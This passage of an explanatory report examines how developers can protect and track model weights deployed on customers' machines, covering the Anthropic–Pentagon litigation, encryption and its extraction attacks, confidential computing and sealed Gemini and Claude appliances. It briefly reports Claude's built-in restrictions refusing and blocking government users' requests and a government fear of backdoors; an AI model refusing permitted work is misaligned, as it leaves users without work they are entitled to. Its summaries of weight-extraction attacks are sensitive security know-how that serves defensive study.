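The US military raised the same fear about Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed put many details of a developer's access on the public record.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. In early March 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military work. A memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation,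 and that the model might contain backdoors.

Anthropic went to court twice because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and in August it won on most of its claims in California. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once the department has a model, Anthropic can't view the department's prompts and has no direct view of how the department uses Claude. It also can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Its role ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the department test before the department approves it. The usage policy is purely a contract term, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

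A safeguard in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score and records it, but the safeguard can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. These scores are the third kind of record in the table, derived from the prompts.

These facts come mostly from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had an interest in showing that it was powerless. But the government didn't rebut them, though it had reason to, and according to the district court, the government backed away from its claim of backdoor access. In April, Anthropic repeated to the appeals court that it has no visibility into the deployed models and no kill switch, in a filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

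The litigation concerned use and control, and nobody alleged that the weights had been copied. But a developer that cannot access the installation or see the prompts has no technical way to detect a second copy, and would have to learn of one from somebody else.

Developers sometimes learn from other people how their models are being used. When Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic became aware of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Michael also said in a declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation while talking to one of the military's software vendors, which suggests that the company knew something about how the military was using it. But customers complain about refusals because refusals get in their way, and they have no similar motive to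 mention a copied file.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, and that these had more than once blocked government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way.

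On this reasoning, Anthropic's influence doesn't depend on a live connection, because the company exerts it through training and the customer receives the result in the weights. Katsas had moved in this direction at the hearing in May, when he suggested setting aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and said that the department was still concerned because "the model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

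In the California case, Anthropic's lack of access was central to its defense, and telemetry showing the company who was reading the weights would have weakened that defense. A developer that wants military customers therefore has a legal reason to avoid telemetry that might reveal a theft, although the Washington ruling went against Anthropic even though it had no access.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

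OpenAI has also put a model on a classified system. It agreed with the US national laboratories to work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory said the plan was to "install" the models on the machine as a resource shared with researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By August 2025, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on the supercomputer's own NVIDIA chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

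The word "weights" doesn't appear in these announcements, but a computer can't run a model on its own chips without the weights, so those of a closed frontier model were on a machine that its developer didn't own. OpenAI is unlikely to receive live telemetry from Venado, because a classified network is cut off from the public internet. It might get usage reports another way, or have staff with security clearances who can visit. But for evidence of copying, it would depend on the laboratory's logs and the laboratory's willingness to share their contents.

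Los Alamos is probably better than a typical company at guarding files, since protecting nuclear weapons secrets is part of its work. OpenAI may reasonably have decided before installation that a leak there was unlikely. The absence of telemetry after installation does not confirm that judgment.

### The Mythos intrusion

By contrast, the intruders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a hosted model. They sent it requests, and there were no reports that they took the weights.

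The people who accessed Mythos belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which provided part of the access. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, says the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices, information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web.

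The journalists appear to have known about the unauthorized access before Anthropic did. Members of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and they still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. They had been using the model continuously since its release, or for about two weeks if they started when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic's statement said that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorized access, which suggests that it had only just been told. Anthropic may have already noticed the group and been quietly watching it, but a company that knew would normally have cut off the access.

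In this case Anthropic or its vendor hosted the model, so the host could have recorded the account, time and text of every request. But intruders using a contractor's access can look much like legitimate users, and apparently nobody identified them. A developer that receives only a daily token count from a customer's data center has far less information for detecting intruders.

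## Encrypted weights and software copy protection

A license check doesn't stop someone from copying readable weights and running them with other software. A vendor can deliver the weights encrypted, so that the file is useless without a key. Encryption stops many thieves, but it is much weaker against the customer, whose machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

### From delivery to computation

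A developer can encrypt a model file before delivery, and the customer can keep it encrypted on disk. An administrator who copies the server's virtual disk, or a burglar who steals the backups, then cannot use the model unless the key is stored on the same disk.

When the server starts, the vendor's program fetches the decryption key from a license server, a license file or a security chip in the machine. It decrypts the weights into memory and passes them to the graphics chips, which multiply them by numbers that represent the user's text. An ordinary graphics chip can only do this with unencrypted weights, so they have to stay in its memory in that form, often for weeks at a time.

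The customer's administrators control the operating system, which can read the memory of the programs it runs. In principle, they can read the decrypted weights or the key whenever the model is running. The vendor can make this slow and tedious by hiding the key in the program's code, decrypting one layer at a time, or making the program stop if somebody inspects it. But all these defenses are code on the customer's machine, which the customer can study and change.

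Sellers of films, e-books and games have the same problem with DRM (digital rights management), the technical measures that restrict what people can do with a file they already have. Ordinary encryption protects two people who trust each other from an eavesdropper. With DRM, the recipient is also the person the seller wants to keep out. The seller has to supply both the encrypted file and the key, so it can only make the key hard to use outside the approved program.

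Homomorphic encryption could let a machine run a model without decrypting the weights, because it allows calculation on encrypted numbers. But according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), such methods are either too slow for phones and similar devices or reduce accuracy too much. The alternative is hardware that hides its memory from the machine's operator, as in a sealed appliance.

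### Models on people's phones

Researchers can't easily inspect models in private data centers, but they can download phone apps, and developers have shipped closed models in those apps for years.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app could get the weights. Protection was more common in China. On the 360 Mobile Assistant store, 66% of apps with models protected them, compared with 26% on Google Play.

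The team then used simple existing tools to try to recover encrypted models from apps running on its own phones. It picked 82 apps but got the model to run in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. It recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). Many developers buy the same models from a few suppliers, so these 18 successes affected 347 apps. The team recovered the models from one loan app even though it had encrypted each model and then encrypted the bundle containing them.

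*THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking phone models, reports a later pilot in which the same method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, compared with 38% in the original study. Some models came out without the information needed to run them, and some apps used decryption routines that the tool didn't recognize. Neither failure rate is good evidence about determined attackers, because Sun and colleagues kept their tools simple to find out what a moderately skilled person could do.

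Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. One of these studies extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, but found that techniques for reading models out of memory often failed on real apps after working in the laboratory. An automated tool called DeMistify was more successful and could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The reviewers conclude that encryption and scrambled code are not enough to stop DeMistify.

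Large companies still ship many models unencrypted. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems, which use them for tasks such as filtering spam and predicting battery use. They found that 368 exposed their weights in plain form. Of these, 281 were separate weight files, or 238 under a stricter test. The other 769 items aren't necessarily encrypted, because for most of them the test could recognize only weights stored as 32-bit numbers.

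Google also puts models on customers' machines. Its Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small relative of the company's closed Gemini models, to any computer that meets the hardware requirements, in a file called weights.bin, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers extracted a model, without running it, from SafetyCore, a Google component that checks images on Android phones. The researchers argue that encryption would not have been enough, since someone with full control of the phone can capture a model as it loads.

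These measurements don't give a rate for data centers. The recovered models that Sun and colleagues list range from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and a developer has less reason to spend money protecting a face tracker than a large language model. Attackers also have more chances with an app on 100 million phones than with a model on five companies' servers. But a server administrator has at least as much control over the machine as a phone's owner, and usually more. If people with ordinary tools can recover most of the encrypted models they manage to run on a phone, a developer shouldn't expect encryption alone to stop a skilled administrator.

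### Scrambled weights and split models

Many processors have a protected area that even the operating system can't read. A developer could run the whole model there, but the area has little memory and can't easily use the graphics chip. Zhang and colleagues report that running a model this way is up to 50 times slower, and *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a 112-fold slowdown for language models.

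Researchers have therefore tried to split the work. A small secret part of the model stays in the protected area, and an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic with weights that are scrambled or that the designers consider safe to expose. The split is meant to make a copy of everything outside the protected area worthless.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying inputs, X, by matrices of weights, W. With scrambling, the protected area gives the graphics chip a scrambled matrix W′, the chip returns XW′, and the protected area uses its secret to turn this into XW. Suppose that one column of W is (2, 1) and the secret is the number 3, by which the column is multiplied to give (6, 3). For the input (1, 4), the chip computes 1 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 18. The protected area divides by 3 and gets 6, the answer for the original column. It can also shuffle the columns and reorder the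 answers afterward. If each column has 8,000 weights, the chip does 8,000 multiplications for every number in the output, and the protected area does one division.

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that, to remove the random part from the answer, the protected area would have to do as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. There would then be no reason to use the graphics chip. Practical designs need secrets with a regular structure because those take little computation to undo, but attackers have repeatedly exploited that structure.

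Zhang and colleagues attacked five designs published between 2020 and 2023 by building a substitute model from the exposed weights, a related public model and a limited number of queries to the protected model. They compared its accuracy with that of a substitute built without the exposed weights. With no protection, the one built with them was 4.28 times as accurate on average. Under the five designs, it was still 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate.

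ShadowNet scrambles the weights it exposes, but the attacker recovered 95% of them, and on average it did no better than no protection. In one test on an image classifier, the attacker's substitute model was right 83.6% of the time with ShadowNet and 83.7% without it, compared with 24.4% for a substitute built without the exposed weights. SOTER, which keeps a fifth of the layers in the protected area, had the best average of the five defenses. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that arithmetic is about 30 times slower in the protected area than on a graphics chip. If those layers do a fifth of the work, the model would take nearly seven times as long to answer.

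The team's own design, TEESlice, starts from a public model and leaves its weights unchanged. The developer trains small private additions and runs only those in the protected area, so the exposed weights contain nothing secret. The attacker's advantage fell to 1.23 times, and TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the computation of the other split designs. It suits a company that has adapted a public model for its own use, but doesn't help a developer that wants to protect all the weights of a model it trained itself.

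*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, presented in 2025) showed that five schemes for scrambling a language model's weights by scaling and shuffling left the columns similar enough to those of the public starting model for an attacker to match them. The paper proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column of weights. On a real Intel processor, ArrowCloak cut the overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with protecting the whole model.

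Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. Their paper, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, shows that sharing one secret column leaves a recoverable pattern across the whole matrix. Without querying the protected model, they rebuilt classifiers that gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Using more secret columns weakens the attack, but each extra column adds computation in the protected area. In one test, agreement fell from 96% with 64 columns to 48% with 512.

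Xiong et al. designed LoRO to be both fast and secure, and reported that a model protected by it took only 1.49 times as long as normal to answer and that attackers gained nothing from the exposed weights. In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues described a weakness that LoRO shares with two other schemes, ArrowCloak and TSQP, and built accurate substitutes for models protected by these schemes. They also proposed a stronger scheme, which on average removed the attacker's advantage, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it is secure in general.

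All these attacks assume that the developer started from a public model, which the attacker can use for comparison. Miqu, which Mistral retrained from Llama 2, would have met that condition. A model trained from scratch may have no public model to compare it with, which would make it harder to attack by these methods, but nobody has shown that it is safe. The language models Zhou and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

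So far no scheme has combined low overhead with a long record of surviving attacks. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes earlier scrambling schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, though it may be biased because it proposes its own scheme. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also finds that defenses for models on phones are partial and add considerable overhead, but notes that many of the attacks depend on strong assumptions about how the model is deployed. A customer with recent NVIDIA server chips, which can protect a model while it runs, may not need a split design. On older graphics chips, the developer has to choose between running the model slowly, scrambling it and trusting the customer.

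### Denuvo and the value of delay

PC games have a much longer public record of attacks on copy protection. Denuvo, a company owned by Irdeto, sells software that adds checks to a game's code so that unauthorized copies won't run. Crackers publish versions that run anyway, so anyone can see how long the protection lasted.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used those dates to estimate what Denuvo is worth to publishers. His sample was 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He had no sales figures, so he estimated them from user reviews and player counts. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue, and a crack after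 six weeks cost about 5%. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, delaying the crack from the first week to after six weeks would cut the loss from $10 million to $2.5 million.

A crack that appeared after twelve weeks made practically no difference to revenue, because most games had already earned nearly all they ever would. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after that point at little cost. If crackers targeted particular kinds of games, that would distort the comparison. Heise's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games weren't cracked faster, but crackers could still have favored games for other reasons, so the estimates are rough.

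Crackers broke Denuvo's protection on six games within a day in early September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). Most of the games, such as *Mortal Kombat 1* from 2023, were old enough for the loss to be small. Crackers also broke the protection on newer games, taking only a month for *Pragmata* and defeating it on a new *LEGO Batman* game at about the time it went on sale. If Volckmann's estimates still apply, Denuvo saved the publisher of *Pragmata* some money and the publisher of *LEGO Batman* almost none.

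Denuvo then sued a cracker known as voices38 for releasing cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). The case is in a US federal court, and voices38 reacted calmly (Sobiraj, *Irdeto-Tochter Denuvo reicht Klage gegen voices38 ein*, 2026). Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, also asked the court to help identify voices38. After that, a second cracking group, DenuvOwO, announced it was quitting (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026). A lawsuit can therefore discourage crackers whom the software failed to stop, although one group's retirement is slim evidence of how often this happens.

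The comparison with AI models is imperfect, mainly because delay is worth less to an AI developer. A game's publisher loses money when thousands of people download a crack instead of buying the game, and most sales come early. A competitor or an intelligence service needs only one copy of a model's weights, and a thief who gets the file after six weeks still has the whole model. Delay has some commercial value because models age. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, and Mistral would presumably have minded more if the employee had leaked its newest one. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when a better one comes out.

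Games are also easier to protect in one way, because Denuvo can add checks to the code that the player has to run, while plain weights can't contain any. But anybody can buy a game and try to crack it. If a developer supplies a model to five companies, only their staff and intruders on their networks can attack it. An AI developer's protection might last longer than Denuvo's simply because fewer skilled people can try to break it.

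### Prevention without detection

Denuvo knew about the 26 cracks because voices38 published them. If voices38 had kept them private, Denuvo's software would not have alerted the company, and Volckmann would have counted the games as uncracked.

Most copy protection, including encrypted weights, makes copying harder but doesn't alert the vendor when somebody succeeds. An administrator who reads the weights from the memory of a licensed server doesn't need a second key, so the vendor's license server receives no unusual request. The vendor's software could send an alert when it detects tampering, but the customer can block the alert.

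In terms of Bayes' rule, encryption lowers p, the prior probability of copying, but barely raises d, the detection rate. Suppose that each of 40 customers has a 5% chance of having had the weights copied, and that encryption would stop four out of five of those thefts. The chance per customer falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one copy among the 40 falls from 87% to 33%. But a year without an alert doesn't lower the 33% further, and the developer can't use it to determine whether encryption stops four out of five thefts or only one.

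Vendors may know little about leaks and unlicensed use of their models. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose apps had exposed models. Five replied, and one of them had not known that its model could leak. Some suppliers sold licenses that worked offline, which one company priced at $50,000 to $200,000 a year, and had no count of the devices using them. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a license, including one license used by 12 companies, which suggests that some of them hadn't paid. They could discover this only because the apps were in public stores, where anyone can compare the files.

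## Sealed appliances and vendor-run racks

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide decrypted weights from a customer's administrators, which software encryption can't do reliably. It also disables debugging tools that would let someone watch a program running in the protected area. By the end of 2026, customers could run Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude on their own sites, on machines that rely on this isolation.

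Large models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to get encrypted weights to a graphics chip with built-in protection, such as NVIDIA's H100. In the first, only the graphics chip can use the decryption key, and the rest of the machine passes along encrypted data. In the second, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the graphics chip. The developer then has to trust the protected areas on both chips, and a flaw in either could expose the model.

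### Releasing the key

The developer sends the weights encrypted and holds back the key until the machine proves what it is running. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The program that will run the model first asks a key broker, the server that controls the key, for a challenge that works only once. The processor then produces a signed report (an attestation) that covers the challenge, a measurement of the program (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program) and a temporary key for the reply. The developer can require an attestation from the graphics chip as well. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. It sends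 the decryption key only if everything meets the developer's conditions, and in a form that only that launch of the program can open. OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs in one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use made-up certificates and skip the graphics chip's cryptography, so passing them shows that the code works as written but not that a real chip can keep the key secret.

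A key broker gives the developer better evidence than a license server does, because encrypted weights can't be used until the broker releases the key. If the developer's conditions name particular machines, a request from any other machine suggests over-deployment or theft, and the broker refuses it.

The broker records only launches, though, and a server that runs for three months without a restart may make only one request. The developer can withdraw access later, but a program that already has the key in memory may keep running until somebody restarts it. An air-gapped machine can't reach a broker on the developer's network, so either the broker has to be on site, where the customer could withhold its records, or somebody has to carry the messages in and out.

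### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to customers' sites through Google Distributed Cloud, its on-premises product, on machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (Shirodkar, 2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models at the time, although OpenAI had a separate agreement with the US national laboratories.

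The air-gapped and connected versions give Google different kinds of control. Google supplies the air-gapped hardware, so it can choose the chips and record their identities before delivery, but it has no connection to the machine afterwards. In the connected version Google manages the software and its updates, according to Sambi, so it can stay in contact with the machine. However, the customer may have owned the hardware for months before the model arrived, and an attestation measures software, so it would not necessarily reveal changes made to the hardware in that time.

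Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists Intel's attestation technology and Confidential VMs, which are virtual machines with encrypted memory, as protection for both the model weights and the customer's prompts while the model is running. Google also provides software that logs every request to the model, for customers who have to satisfy auditors. These logs would help reconstruct what staff had asked Gemini, but would not help detect a second copy of the weights.

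Other developers are following. Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reports that Gemini 3.0 is in preview on Dell servers with NVIDIA's confidential computing. It also reports that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, plans to bring its latest models to Dell's machines with the same protection.

### The Cirrascale appliance

Cirrascale offers Gemini on a single server, built by Dell and certified by Google, with eight NVIDIA GPUs. It launched the product as a preview in April 2026 and expected general availability in June or July. The server can run in Cirrascale's data center or the customer's, with no connection to the internet or to Google.

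Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, described the protections in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model is held only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If anyone violates the confidential-computing protections, the machine shuts itself down and records the violation. It must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

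This is a seller's account of its own product, and Cirrascale left both the volatile memory and the marker out of its press release of the same day. Driggers also didn't say how the model is restored after an ordinary power cut. The server may keep an encrypted copy on disk and need only the key, in which case "gone" means that the readable version is gone. Or somebody may have to load the model again from outside, which would be less convenient for the customer but would involve a request that Google could record at every restart.

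To load a new version of Gemini, the appliance connects briefly to Google, and it can use a private line. For customers who can never connect, Cirrascale takes the old server away and delivers another with the new version. Driggers promised that the old machine would be "purged, all the data gone". Customers will welcome this, but if the purge removes the system logs along with the prompts, the marker may be the only record of tampering left on the machine.

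The appliance would probably have stopped the Miqu leak, because the employee would have had no readable file to copy. It also makes over-deployment difficult, since customers can't read the model to clone it and have to order another Gemini server if they want a second one.

### Claude in AWS AI Factories

In December 2026, Anthropic first allowed Claude to run in customers' own data centers, through AWS AI Factories, the vendor-run racks that AWS had introduced a year earlier. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal-technology company Forlex and the energy company Petrobras among the organizations looking to use it. Customers can get the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and in some places Fable, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026).

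AWS runs the racks to the same standards as its own data centers. Customers manage each AI Factory through its parent Region, one of the groups of data centers that make up AWS's public cloud, so the arrangement depends on a network connection. Prompts and answers stay on site unless the customer chooses to use outside services. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no description from either company of a way to run Claude without a connection, so a customer who needs an air gap can use Gemini but apparently not Claude.

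The security depends on Nitro, AWS's hardware for isolating workloads from the people who operate the machines. AWS says its staff cannot log in to Nitro hosts or read the memory of the virtual machines on them. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) lists Nitro v7 among the hardware AWS presented on 1 December. This version provides what Amazon calls "Zero Operator Access" for NVIDIA's graphics chips and for Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. Amazon gives Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises deployment, according to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026).

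An outside party verified the limits on operators in an earlier version of Nitro, according to a 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of the new Zero Operator Access claim and found none. The product is days old, so AWS may well have a check under way, but for now customers and developers are relying on AWS's own claim.

Amazon also says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but its summary of the deal doesn't specify them. They might include measures described in a paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company. In the system it describes, only the program that runs the model can read the weights, the developer can confirm that this is the program it authorized, and the developer can trace where the weights go inside it. The paper sets out design principles, and Anthropic could have asked AWS for more or less.

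OpenAI's models may be available in the same way. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) and *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) both report that AI Factories will offer them. Business Quarter cites a confirmation from Anthropic but none from OpenAI. In its 1 December announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote about its models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that also delivers models inside AI Factories. The reports are plausible because Bedrock provides a technical path, but they still need confirmation from OpenAI or AWS.

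### Customer data and model weights

Many of these security promises concern the customer's data, and they could all be kept even if the customer could easily copy the model from the machine. Amazon says that model providers have no access to customer content and that nobody will use it for training. Driggers guarantees that customers' inputs and outputs are secure. Dell presents confidential computing on its Gemini servers as a way for organizations to keep control over their data.

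Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the customer's data and protecting the model weights as independent, and a system can do either or both. The same encrypted memory can serve both purposes. To protect the customer's data, it has to keep out the developer and the cloud company, who are usually remote and would have to get in through software, whereas to protect weights on premises it has to keep out the customer, who has physical access to the machine. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, makes the same distinction, saying that existing products protect the customer while the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer".

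If Zero Operator Access prevents AWS's staff from reading a virtual machine's memory, it also prevents them from reading Claude's weights there, which lowers the risk to Anthropic from a dishonest AWS technician. But it doesn't establish what the customer's staff could do to a server in their own building, which Anthropic also needs to know.

The two aims can also conflict. A customer who wants proof that the system doesn't leak prompts will want to inspect the program that handles them, but that program may reveal the model's structure, which the developer may want to keep secret along with the weights. Strong privacy also deprives the developer of evidence, because an operator who can't read a machine's memory can't check it for signs of an intruder.

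### What reaches the developer

| Arrangement | What the developer may learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped Gemini appliance | That somebody set off the tamper protection | When the machine comes back |
| Gemini appliance that connects for updates | That the customer hasn't collected a new version | After a new version comes out |
| Claude in an AWS rack | What AWS's logs show about the machines, if AWS passes it on | Possibly within minutes |
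| Any machine that gets its key from a broker | Each launch and each refused request | At the launch |
| A sealed machine with none of these | Nothing beyond the claim that nobody can extract the weights | Never |

The tamper marker is the closest any of these products comes to an alarm for stolen weights, but it mainly detects failed attempts. Suppose customers make 100 attempts to extract the weights, and the hardware detects 95 and shuts down in time. The developer could receive 95 markers. The other five attempts succeed because the hardware doesn't detect them, so they leave no marker and the developer doesn't learn that the weights were copied.

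This affects what a clean machine is worth as evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given customer tries to copy the model, and the hardware again misses one attempt in twenty. The chance that the customer has a copy is then 0.25% before the machine comes back and 0.26% if it comes back without a marker. The chance rises slightly because the developer can now rule out a failed attempt. If the hardware missed half of all attempts, the figures would be 2.5% and 2.6%. In both cases, the clean machine adds no reassurance beyond that provided by the strength of the seal, which the developer has to establish in some other way.

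Markers are more useful for estimating how often people attempt tampering across many customers. If 8% of customers had tampered with their machines and the hardware detected 95% of attempts, the chance of getting 40 machines back without a single marker would be only about 4%, so 40 unmarked machines would be good evidence that few customers are trying. If the hardware detected only half the attempts, that chance would be about 20% and the evidence would be weaker.

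A marker can also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty part or a technician's mistake, and the developer sees it only if the customer returns the machine. Cirrascale lets some customers buy the hardware outright, and a customer who has tampered with their own server has little reason to send it back. The developer should therefore treat a shut-down machine that is never returned as a warning.

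A missed reconnection is weaker evidence, because a bank may stay on an old version of Gemini for a year simply because it has tested that version and its regulator has accepted it. Driggers mentioned no deadline for updates. If there is none, Google can't tell a cautious customer from one who doesn't want it to examine the machine.

AWS's logs could be much better, because AWS runs the machines continuously and can notice within minutes when a server stops responding. Only its own staff may work on the equipment, so anyone else who opens a server does so without authorization. But servers also fail for ordinary reasons. If each of 1,000 servers fails once every two years, about ten fail every week, and one more outage would not stand out. AWS would have to check each failed server for signs of tampering before repairing it.

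Anthropic would then depend on AWS to pass the information on. AWS has more reason to do so than a customer who is stealing the model, because it wants developers to keep trusting it with their weights. But it might hesitate to accuse a government that had just bought an AI Factory if its only evidence was a few unexplained outages.

AWS's control over the racks also helps against misuse that doesn't involve breaking hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud operator without access to the data may still be able to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service through its administration tools. In an AI Factory, AWS handles the infrastructure, so a customer can't quietly set up a second installation of Claude. But Anthropic has to trust AWS not to do so itself, or at least to keep a reliable record if it does.

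### Physical access

Attestation depends on a secret signing key inside the processor. Pogorelec points out that if an attacker extracts this key from the hardware, signatures made with it will still be valid, so they can't be told apart from authorized ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips. OPAQUE refers people to that work and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

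An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. A broker that accepts any genuine chip would send that computer the decryption key. The attacker could then read the weights, and the developer's records would show a normal launch. The broker checks for revoked certificates, but the chipmaker can revoke one only after learning that somebody has the matching key. The developer can reduce the risk by accepting only the chips in machines it has approved. The attacker would then need one of those machines, which a customer with an appliance already has.

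This is why the machine's location matters. In a cloud company's data center, an outsider has to get past the guards and then find the right server among thousands, and a dishonest employee has to avoid being seen by colleagues or the company's cameras. A customer who houses the machine controls the doors and cameras, knows which server holds the model, and can work on it for weeks. If the site is air-gapped, nobody outside will notice that the server is off.

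With a vendor-run rack, the customer controls the building, but AWS staff visit, and AWS can see when a machine drops off the network. A determined customer could still keep the staff out for a day and blame a power failure. AWS and Anthropic would have grounds for suspicion, and AWS could stop serving that customer, but that would not recover any weights already extracted.

An employee who wants to share a model on the internet will seldom have the skill to break into a protected processor. A rival company or an intelligence service can hire people with that skill, and has reason to keep the theft secret. A year without a public leak is therefore weaker evidence that a model has not been stolen if it is sealed than if customers hold it as ordinary files.

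Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to five security levels for model weights from the research organization RAND. RAND recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities, and they are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. At those levels, the protected hardware must resist physical attack, the machine must generate and keep its keys inside the protected area, and somebody must audit and sign the code in advance. Zero Operator Access would not meet the first requirement by itself, because it concerns what AWS's operators can reach. Cirrascale's shutdown and marker are aimed at people who tamper with the machine, but Driggers does not indicate how well they would work against an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory.

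## Marks that tie a leaked copy to one customer

If someone extracts readable weights from a customer's machine, sealed or not, the developer's next chance to learn of it is when the copy turns up somewhere else. If the developer slightly changed each customer's copy before delivery and recorded the changes, it can then identify whose copy leaked.

### Model fingerprints and customer marks

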